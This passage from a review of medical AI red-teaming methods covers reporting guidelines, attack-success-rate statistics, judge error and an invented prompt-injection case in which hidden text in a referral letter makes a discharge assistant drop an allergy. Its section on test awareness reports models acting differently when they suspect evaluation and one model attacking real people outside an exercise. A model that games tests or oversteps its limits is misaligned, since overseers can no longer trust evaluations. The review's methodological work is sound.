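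Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did compare doctors with and without a language model, but they planted no errors. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors' median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two trials used different doctors and cases, so their scores cannot be combined to supply the missing comparison.

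An earlier experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish trust, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system was simulated and not a language model. Each radiologist saw both correct and wrong suggestions, so CONSORT's usual two-group format fits this experiment less well than the Pakistani trial.

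CONSORT-AI suits the Pakistani trial well. Its items cover the training the doctors needed, the recommendations they saw and how they used them. Under item 19, the team would also explain how it established that the control group's recommendations were free of errors. This matters because a model error in that group would make the planted errors look less harmful than they were.

CONSORT-AI, however, has no specific item for how researchers devised the planted errors, even though these errors are the intervention itself. A subtle error is harder to catch than an absurd one, so readers need to know who wrote the errors, how plausible other doctors found them and how much they could harm a patient. Readers also need to know whether the researchers warned participants that the advice might be wrong, and whether they told participants the truth afterwards.

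These trials can estimate how often the person checking the output misses an error, which an attack study cannot. The earlier calculation for the discharge assistant assumed that doctors miss one omission in ten, and a trial like the invented one could measure that rate. It would not show whether an attacker could make the assistant omit the allergy, so a hospital would need an attack study as well.

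Trials can also test remedies for automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised doctors to test whether prompts designed to change their behaviour would reduce it. CONSORT-AI fits this design too, because the study also concerns what doctors do with the model's advice.

### DECIDE-AI and early use in care

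Most randomised evidence on diagnostic support comes from written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. DECIDE-AI covers a later stage, when a decision-support system is first used in real care on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, says DECIDE-AI applies before larger studies and addresses safety and human factors (how people work with the system). According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 20 stakeholder groups.

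*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. It covers the intended patients and users, current practice and how the system will fit into the care pathway. The suggested contents of the abstract include the number of patients and users, the main safety measures and the human factors studied.

If the hospital tried the discharge assistant on two wards for a month, DECIDE-AI would be a good guide to reporting the pilot. Readers would learn how many doctors used the assistant, how often they corrected a draft and whether any patient came to harm. The hospital could not ethically plant hidden text in real patients' letters, so it would again attack a copy of the assistant and report the threat model and controls for those tests separately.

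### Matching the study to the guideline

Existing advice on choosing a guideline does not cover adversarial testing. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow* (Frutuoso, 2025) matches five guidelines to types of study, such as trials, prediction models and systematic reviews, but none to adversarial tests.

The usual solution is to combine guidelines, but this can become laborious. REFINE's developers recommend CONSORT-AI for the design of a language-model trial and REFINE for the model. With CONSORT 2025 as the base, the combination has 88 main items, none of which specifically requires a description of the attacker. The table therefore gives one main guideline for each situation where possible, and lists the information authors still need to add.

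| Type of study | Main guideline | What authors should add |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack, with no human participants | CHART if a chatbot gives health advice, otherwise TRIPOD-LLM | Threat model, control condition, number of attempts and stopping rule, severity of harm, notice to the developer |
| Chatbot audit, using ordinary or misleading questions | CHART | Share of questions designed to mislead, results for the same questions without the false claim |
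| Human-in-the-loop trial, with people randomised to correct or faulty advice | CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI | How the team devised the errors, their plausibility and severity, what participants knew, model settings from REFINE |
| Live deployment | DECIDE-AI for a first pilot; CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI if the team randomises patients or wards; SQUIRE if a hospital is improving its own system | Who can alter the system's inputs, results of attacks on a separate copy, errors that staff caught or missed |

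## What does an attack success rate measure?

The discharge assistant's attack success rate of 40% (20 of 50 drafts omitted the allergy) depends on how the test was set up and scored as well as on the assistant. The table shows how the rate might change if the testers changed one thing at a time. All the figures are invented.

| Change to the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 50 (40%) |
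| Newer version of the model | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| A program rewrites each letter after a failed attempt | 41 of 50 (82%) |
| Five drafts per letter, success if any draft omits the allergy | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Success only if the draft also recommends a penicillin | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| All 200 letters the team wrote, not the 50 that worked best | 24 of 200 (12%) |

All six results could be correct. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. To define that probability, authors have to state what counts as success, what range of cases the probability covers, how they combine several attempts on one case into a single result, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's information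 and resources. In many papers the "attack success rate" is the share of cases in which the attacker eventually succeeded, which can be much higher than the share of individual attempts that worked.

### One attempt or many

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time, whichever letter the testers use, and each try is independent. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. In general, an attack that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

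| Success per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Real letters differ in how well they work. If 5% of the letters always succeeded and the rest never did, the success rate would be 5% whether each letter got one attempt or 20. Readers therefore can't convert a one-attempt rate into a best-of-20 rate unless the paper includes results for each letter.

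Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison with this flaw. Huang and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on the same open model and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. They judged one response to each request for the established method, but for their own they collected 392 responses to each request and judged only the one a scoring model rated most promising. If each try has only a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. The comparison therefore cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

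They also measured how often repeating a request, without any attack, produces a harmful response. They sent 160 harmful requests, unaltered, to a small open model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same model, Chu and colleagues had reported 31% when they sent each unaltered request once, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, which made about 50 attempts per request. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Even so, much of the best method's apparent effectiveness could have come from the number of attempts.

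The threat model determines which rate a reader needs. A member of staff trying to jailbreak the discharge assistant can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, so the best-of-many rate is appropriate. When someone tampers with a referral letter, the assistant normally writes one draft from it, which the attacker never sees, so the one-attempt rate is more relevant. But if that attacker tampers with letters for 20 patients, a 5% rate gives a 64% chance that at least one draft omits an allergy. Reporting the rate after one, five and 20 attempts would serve readers concerned with any of these attackers.

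### Small samples

In Lee and colleagues' test of flagship models, GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in all five attacked runs and in none of its five controls. An exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with such a result. For 5 of 5, the interval runs from about 48% to 100%, because a true rate of 47.8% would produce five failures in five runs only 2.5% of the time. For 0 of 5, it runs from 0% to about 52%.

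| Result in Lee and colleagues' experiments | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, controls: 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% to 52% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, attacked: 4 of 5 | 80% | 28% to 99% |
| GPT-5, attacked: 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| Three small models, attacked: 102 of 108 | 94.4% | 88% to 98% |

These intervals assume that the runs are independent. They are two-sided, with 2.5% of the error on each side. A one-sided limit puts all 5% on one side, which would lower the upper limit for 0 of 5 to 45%, so authors should state whether their limits are one-sided or two-sided.

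The attack clearly had an effect on GPT-5, even though the intervals for its attacked runs and controls overlap slightly. If the attack had no effect and five of the ten runs were going to be unsafe anyway, the chance that all five would be attacked runs would be 1 in 252. The attack succeeded in 4 of 5 runs on Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 5 of 5 on GPT-5, but with only five attacked runs per model, this difference is no real evidence that Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted the attack better.

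### Repeated runs of the same case

The last interval in the table is too narrow because the 108 dialogues came from only 12 scenarios. If a model recommends ginseng to a patient once, it will probably do so again when the patient uses the same words.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a standard correction from survey statistics to this problem. The correction divides the number of results by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to give the effective sample size. Here m is the number of results in each group of related results, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always identical. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, m is 9 because each scenario produced nine attacked dialogues (three runs on each of three models).

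| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 108 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 22 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 |

The published results allow a rough estimate of ρ because the six failed attacks all occurred in three scenarios on one model, Claude 3 Haiku. Analysis of variance puts ρ at about 0.13 across all three models, which makes the 108 dialogues about as informative as 52 independent ones. For Claude 3 Haiku alone, ρ is about 0.63, and its 36 dialogues are about as informative as 16 independent ones. The margin of error around its 83% attack success rate should therefore be about one and a half times as wide as it would be if the dialogues were independent. Both estimates of ρ are very uncertain because so few attacks failed.

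GPT-4o-mini failed in all 36 of its attacked dialogues, so ρ can't be estimated from its results, which don't vary. The lower limit on its failure rate is 90% if the dialogues are independent. It falls to 74% if the three runs of a scenario always agree, because the team then has only 12 independent results, all failures. The attack is highly effective either way, but someone comparing GPT-4o-mini with another model would need to know which limit to use.

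The design effect is only an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact interval. A statistician would instead use a statistical model that accounts for the grouping. Authors can make this analysis possible by publishing the result of every run with its scenario, model and run number.

Authors also need to count successes and attempts in the same units. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported harmful output for four of 328 requests. But the company had sampled five responses to each request, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a request to be counted as harmful, between four and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. The card does not give enough information to narrow that range.

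### Intervals for cases that someone chose

A confidence interval accounts for chance in how a sample is drawn. For example, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, prepared 1,500 medical scenarios and randomly selected 690 for testing. Confidence intervals around their results would show how far the results for the 690 might differ from those for all 1,500. They would not account for the decisions of the three clinicians who created the scenarios.

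Lee and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios and used them all, rather than sampling from a larger set. An interval around their 94.4% can show how much the result might vary if someone ran the same scenarios again. If the 12 are typical of what the team would write, the interval can also apply to further scenarios by the same people. It cannot apply to the questions patients ask or the attacks criminals would attempt, and repeating the same scenarios would narrow the interval without changing this. The interval is still worth reporting as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty, since the choice of cases can only add to it.

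The same caution applies when a model passes a test. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of prompts puts no upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use unless researchers can show how the result relates to that rate. The prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were at least three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real users' queries. The designers wanted prompts that resembled attacks, so this difference does not make the benchmarks bad tests. However, Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

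### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the probabilities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing, which rules out comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-392 rate. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its probability, and that validity depends on the test cases and the judge.

Test cases can fail this requirement if they do not involve harm. One of Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests was for advice on using adult dating apps successfully. An answer would count as a safety failure even though it would not break any reasonable reading of the model providers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A medical test would have the same flaw if it counted every answer that mentioned a dose as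 dangerous.

Judge error can create a difference between two equally safe models. If a judge has a known sensitivity (the share of harmful responses it flags) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags), the expected result is:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful responses half the time, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The table shows the counts for 100 responses from each model.

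| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model B looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on the two models, even though the same judge scored both with equal accuracy. Judge errors also differed between models in one published jailbreak study, where the judges often mistook a safe type of answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. Authors should therefore report the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately for each model.

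When harm is rare, false positives can make up most of the reported attack success rate. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The reported rate would be 5.9%, and about five of every six flagged responses would be harmless. A control condition helps to estimate the false positives, because the judge should flag about as many harmless responses there as under attack.

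Medical answers are hard for automated judges to score because a dangerous answer can sound caring. Feier and colleagues at the health technology company John Snow Labs used GPT-5 to score the responses of 11 models, and clinicians reviewed 10% of the responses. Most of the clinicians' corrections concerned urgent problems such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 tended to score these answers too generously when sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. Clinicians reviewed every high-risk scenario but only some of the routine ones, so the correction rate among reviewed responses would probably overstate GPT-5's overall error rate. GPT-5 was also one of the 11 models tested, so it may have favoured its own answers.

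### A search that continues until the model fails

Pan and colleagues' automated study of 15 models shows how attempts, case selection and judging combine. Its test on examination questions added a sixteenth model and used 100 of the questions each model had first answered correctly. The attacking program stopped after five rounds or at the first answer that was wrong according to the altered question's answer key. Testing one model cost about $8 to $12.

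The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions. The 94% in the abstract is the median across models. The group averages, 86.7% for proprietary models and 98% for open-source ones, imply a mean of about 91%.

All of these are best-of-five rates. If every question were equally hard and the rounds were independent, a 43% chance of failure in each round would produce a 94% failure rate after five rounds. For o4-mini, the equivalent chance per round would be 21%. The real rounds were not independent, because the program adapted its approach, but the calculation shows how repeated attempts can turn a moderate failure rate into a high one.

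Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the altered questions. Physicians who checked samples found that 96% of the questions with inverted wording were valid, but only 86% of those with extra answer options. If the answer key for an altered question is wrong, a correct answer counts as a failure and ends the search. Invalid questions may therefore be more common among the recorded failures than among all the altered questions. The program had its own validity check, but a physician's review of the questions on which it stopped would show how many failures came from invalid questions.

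Pan and colleagues also tested the six best models on 192 open-ended health cases, using one altered prompt per case. They counted a failure when the new response broke a safety or quality criterion that the original response had met. The average failure rate was 76%. Harmless rewordings of the same prompts would have been a useful control, because any change in wording may cause a model to drop a point from its answer.

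The 86% privacy leak rate is a control rate, not an attack success rate, although the abstract's statement that leaks "were elicited in 86% of scenarios" makes it sound like the result of an attack. The models disclosed private information in 86% of the 81 scenarios when the researchers simply asked for it, and in 67% when the researchers told them to obey privacy law. The researchers then attacked only the models that had leaked in fewer than 80% of scenarios after that instruction. Combining four ways of disguising the request raised those models' average leak rate to 91%. The 86% is arguably more worrying than a successful attack would be, because the models leaked without being attacked.

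In a test of bias, the team checked whether irrelevant changes to 415 clinical questions altered the models' recommendations. Adding a sentence that encouraged a common reasoning error, such as deferring to authority, altered them in 81% of cases on average. Changes to the patient's identity, language and emotional tone each did so in about 24%. At least one of the four changes altered the recommendation in 87% of cases. This figure, too, counts a case as a success if any of several attempts succeeded.

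The test for false medical statements involved no attack either. It used 131 prompts on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already failed, originally from Crystal Chang and colleagues' red-teaming event. The reported average of 74% is therefore the rate at which newer models fail on prompts chosen because older models had failed on them.

That 74% seems to include a correction for judge error. The article's averages for nine proprietary models (62.6%) and six open-source models (72.5%) imply an overall rate of about 67%. The judge had a sensitivity of 83.2%, and the other published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 19%. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a true rate of (0.67 − 0.19) / (0.83 − 0.19), or about 74% when the inputs are not rounded. Pan and colleagues were right to use this correction, but it assumes that the judge makes mistakes as often on the newer models' answers as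 on the answers used to check it.

The judges agreed closely with physicians on the other open-ended tasks. On privacy, the automated judge matched two physicians' consensus on 186 of 200 responses (93%). According to the methods section, the kappa of 0.952 cited in the article's discussion section as evidence for this judge measures agreement between the two physicians. For the open-ended health cases, the judge matched the physicians on 189 of 197 items (96%).

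False medical statements were harder to judge. The team's GPT-based judge reached a kappa of 0.638 against the physicians' verdicts, while a version built on Claude reached 0.369. Another team could therefore report a quite different attack success rate for the same responses by choosing a different judge.

### What a clean result shows

Readers also need to know how much to be reassured when testers find nothing. Kaur, who works in the research group of the security company APIsec, measures this with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptably safe. A ratio of 1 means the result gives no reason to favor either possibility.

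Suppose testers send a model 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, and see no harmful answers. They want to know whether the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would pass 77% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the higher one at 44% instead of 50%.

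The evidence is weak even if the alternative is a perfect model that never causes harm, which should be easier to tell apart from the riskier model than one with half the risk. A perfect model would always pass, so the ratio would be 0.59 and the probability that the model is the riskier one would fall only to 37%.

The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms. If the model causes harm either once in 100 prompts or once in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. The table shows how many independent prompts, all without a harmful answer, are needed to reduce the odds of the higher rate by a given factor when the lower rate is half the higher one.

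| Harm rate of the riskier model | To halve the odds | To cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |

Testers can always report an upper limit on the harm rate. If none of 520 independent prompts produces harm, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is more informative than saying the model passed, because readers can see that the test has not ruled out a harm rate of one in 1,000. Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%.

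The calculation changes when testers adapt their attacks. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign, not 100 independent tests. But a single campaign can provide strong evidence if its chance of success differs greatly between safe and unsafe models. Kaur imagines a procedure that succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to one-ninth of their previous value.

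If the procedure instead succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failed campaign is equally likely with either, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A successful campaign would not help testers tell which kind of model they faced either, although it would still prove that the model can fail in the way tested. Kaur therefore argues that a high attack success rate does not make a red-teaming procedure good.

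A model can fail 90% of the time in an adversarial test and still be safe, meaning that its risk in use is acceptable. The attack success rate could be high because the attack used access that no real attacker has, or because the judge counted harmless answers as harmful. Pan and colleagues' open-ended health test had a related problem in that it gave a buyer little help in choosing among models. All six failed at high rates, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (P = .43).

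Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the attack on a model known to have the weakness. Clinical laboratories do the same when they include a known positive sample to check that a test can detect what it is meant to detect. The hospital with the discharge assistant could keep an old version that followed hidden text as its control. If an attack works on the old version but fails on the new one, the hospital has some evidence of improvement. If it fails on both, the attack may be weak. The hospital would also need to know how often the attack succeeds against an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is harder to estimate.

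### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. A recent model might suspect one if a scripted pregnant patient asks about nausea just as a fabricated study on thalidomide appears. Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (June 2026) that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

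Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. Adding an opening line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% to 53%). The experiment was small and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that a test which had little effect on one version's behaviour may distort the next version's.

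Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. A medical model that treats a safety test as a test of obedience might therefore give more dangerous advice in the test than it would give a patient.

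Neither experiment concerned medical advice, so the size and direction of any effect on medical red teaming are unknown. Developers may not know this even for their own models. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

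Test awareness especially weakens results in which no attack succeeds. Kaur notes that if a model infers it is being tested and adopts a single strategy in response, its answers are no longer independent evidence. The correlation between answers used in the design effect then approaches 1, so 520 safe answers could provide little more evidence than one.

Testers should still take failures seriously. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In reruns, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

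A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for references to a test will miss some cases. Written reasoning may also become less useful for this purpose. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

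Medical testers can measure the effect by varying how artificial the test looks. For the discharge assistant, they could run the same 50 letters once in a bare script and once in a realistic copy of the hospital's record system, with ordinary charts before and after them. If the assistant omits the allergy from 5 drafts in the script and 20 in the copy, the script result is a poor guide to how the assistant behaves on the wards.

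## When does a failure found by testers say something about patients?

A test ends when the model answers. Even if the model would behave exactly the same way on the wards, a patient comes to harm only if several other events also occur. For the discharge assistant, the invented estimate given earlier, two allergic reactions per ten million discharges, came from multiplying the probabilities of those events.

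The table shows that calculation, with the final step split in two, alongside a more ordinary way the assistant could omit the allergy. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Hidden text in the referral letter | Allergy recorded only in a nursing note |
|---|---|---|
| The condition arises | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| The assistant omits the allergy | 40% | 20% |
| The doctor misses the omission | 10% | 10% |
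| A prescriber relies on the summary and gives a penicillin | 10% | 10% |
| The patient has an allergic reaction | 50% | 50% |
| Reactions per 10 million discharges of allergic patients | 2 | 500 |

Red teaming measures the second step. In this example, the assistant fails half as often on untidy charts as it does under the attack, but untidy charts cause 250 times as many reactions because they are much more common.

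The second step may also contribute little to the uncertainty about harm. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time could succeed at most two and a half times as often. But the hospital may not know whether hidden text appears in one letter in 1,000 or one in a million, a thousandfold difference. Testing the attack on more letters would narrow the confidence interval around the 40% but would not show how often hidden text appears.

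Trials that give doctors faulty advice can supply the third figure, the share of errors that doctors miss. But combining figures from separate studies may mislead, because doctors who catch nine in ten ordinary omissions might catch fewer if an attacker has made the summary look complete.

### A fifth of responses

Crystal Chang and colleagues' *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* produced one of the field's most quoted figures for the second step. Its 80 participants wrote 376 prompts, and the team ran each one on four versions of ChatGPT, for a total of 1,504 responses. The organisers asked for realistic scenarios and ruled out commands that nobody would use in medical care, but they also had participants write difficult prompts tailored to expose weaknesses. Two medical students assessed each response, and a third settled any disagreement.

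| Model | Inappropriate responses | Responses flagged for safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97 of 376 (25.8%) | 27 (7.2%) |
| GPT-4.0 | 62 of 376 (16.5%) | 14 (3.7%) |
| GPT-4.0 with internet access | 67 of 376 (17.8%) | 16 (4.3%) |
| GPT-4o | 77 of 376 (20.5%) | 14 (3.7%) |
| All | 303 of 1,504 (20.1%) | 71 (4.7%) |

(The abstract rounds the figures for GPT-4.0 and GPT-4o down to 16% and 20.4%.)

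The label "inappropriate" covered factual errors, bias and breaches of privacy as well as dangerous advice. One published example of an inappropriate response is a refusal to give an antidepressant dose for a 92-year-old. The safety flag relates more closely to patient harm because it marks statements that could hurt a patient who followed them.

A type of task can rank high on one of the two measures and low on the other. Of the seven types, fact-checking had the highest rate of inappropriate responses (23.9%) and the lowest rate of safety flags (5 of 280, or 1.8%). Treatment plans had the lowest rate of inappropriate responses (16.1%) and the highest rate of safety flags (33 of 448, or 7.4%). A hospital that ranked uses of ChatGPT by the headline measure, the rate of inappropriate responses, would have put the most hazardous use last. Allaf and Ozcan make a similar point about hallucination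 rates, which count a fabricated citation and a fabricated treatment protocol equally, although a clinician would use them differently.

The failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. At least one of the four versions of ChatGPT gave an inappropriate response to 178 of the 376 prompts (47%), but all four did so for only 12 (3%).

The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* cites the article and describes it as a red-teaming exercise, but its next sentence gives 20.1% as the share of "large language model responses in medical contexts" with inappropriate content. That figure comes from testing four versions of one product on prompts written to be hard. Anyone who quotes the sentence alone will present it as a result about medical AI in general.

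The same review reverses another of the article's findings. Crystal Chang and colleagues counted 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately but at least one newer version had not. The review reports this as "a 21.5% improvement in hallucination detection between model versions". Some of the 81 differences may reflect chance variation between runs.

The confusion comes partly from the original abstract, which describes the 21.5% as a share of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5, but 81 is 21.5% of all 376 prompts and 29% of the 279 that GPT-3.5 answered appropriately. According to the review's abstract, interdisciplinary red teams improve hallucination detection by 20–40%. The misread 21.5% is the only individual result in the review's main text that could support that range.

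### "Half the time"

For an audit published in *BMJ Open*, Tiller and colleagues asked five public chatbots ten questions on each of five subjects in February 2025: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers. They judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, a total of 49.6%.

The researchers called their approach "adversarial-like" and designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or harmful advice. According to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*, they asked whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits. The second question assumes that raw milk has health benefits. People ask chatbots such things, so the audit is more realistic than many attack studies, but its questions are not a sample of what people ask.

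The 49.6% also depends on the mix of questions. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, and each subject counted equally. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The same chatbots would probably have scored better with more questions about vaccines, or more questions with a single correct answer.

The press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, explains how the researchers designed the questions and, further down, includes their warning that the approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are. CIDRAP put "half the time" in its headline and the warning near the end. The Nightly told readers that the audit was designed as a "real-world" test. HealthDay (2026) did better with hardly any more words by reporting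 in its first sentence that chatbots perform poorly on "misinformation-prone health topics".

The press release also appears to misstate the result for Grok, xAI's chatbot. It lists 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic, but the abstract gives Grok a z-score of 2.07, which measures how far its count was above the number expected by chance. If all five chatbots were equally likely to give highly problematic answers, each would be expected to give about ten of the 49. A z-score of 2.07 corresponds to 15 such answers from Grok, whereas 29 would give a z-score of about 7.6. The correct figure is therefore probably 15 of 50 (30%), and the 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

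Tiller and colleagues defined a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay user to ineffective treatment or harm if the user followed it without professional guidance. The audit did not observe what anyone did with the answers, so the definition assumes that users follow them without that guidance. This is a sensible way to grade advice, but finding that half of the answers are problematic does not mean that half of users are at risk.

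### Who decides whether a test is realistic?

Yu Chang and colleagues relied on doctors' judgement to decide whether tests were clinically plausible. For their scoping review, they searched five databases and two preprint servers and narrowed 9,440 records to 33 studies. Two board-certified physicians independently coded whether each study's tests resembled something a clinician might ask in routine work. The physicians settled disagreements by discussion and could call on a third, senior specialist. They coded 11 studies as yes, 19 as no and three as mixed. The main text gives no figure for how often the two physicians agreed at first.

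Involving experts made only a modest difference to whether a study's tests were plausible. Eight of the 19 studies that involved experts in the relevant field used plausible tests, compared with three of the other 14.

Of the 19 implausible studies, 15 were classed that way for "intentional misrepresentation", meaning the prompt was meant to deceive the model. Three more used material that would not occur in clinical work, such as notes with the medical terms replaced by artificial placeholders. The remaining one changed a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex. By these rules, a false statement is plausible if it could come from a patient's faulty memory, a handover mistake or an incomplete record and the user wants clarification, but the same statement is implausible if the aim is to make the model accept it.

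This distinction makes sense for describing what researchers are trying to do, but it is less useful for predicting what a model will do. If a tired doctor and a researcher type the same wrong drug name, the model receives the same text, whatever the intention behind it. The physicians coded the prompt-injection experiment by Lee and colleagues as implausible, which is fair for routine care. They gave the same code to a study by Omar and colleagues, though its invented details look more like errors that could appear in a real chart.

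Plausibility is also different from frequency. A clinician might plausibly ask a question that comes up once a decade, while an attack no clinician would think of could arrive every day during a criminal campaign. The yes-or-no code therefore does not supply the first figure in the chain, but it does help readers notice when a study gives them no basis for estimating it.

Yu Chang and colleagues describe stress tests and clinically plausible tests as complementary, and do not want researchers to abandon attacks. They suggest adding plausibility to guidelines such as CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI. One of the 11 studies they coded as plausible has "red teaming" in its title. They excluded tools that only summarise information, including those that write discharge summaries, so their results do not cover systems like the discharge assistant.

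### Invented details in clinical notes

In a 2025 test, Omar and colleagues gave six models 300 short cases they had written, each with one invented laboratory result, physical sign or disease, according to the software vendor Respan. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. They then repeated the test with a one-line warning in the prompt.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
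|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best-performing model | 53% | 23% |

Changing the temperature setting made no significant difference, Omar and colleagues found.

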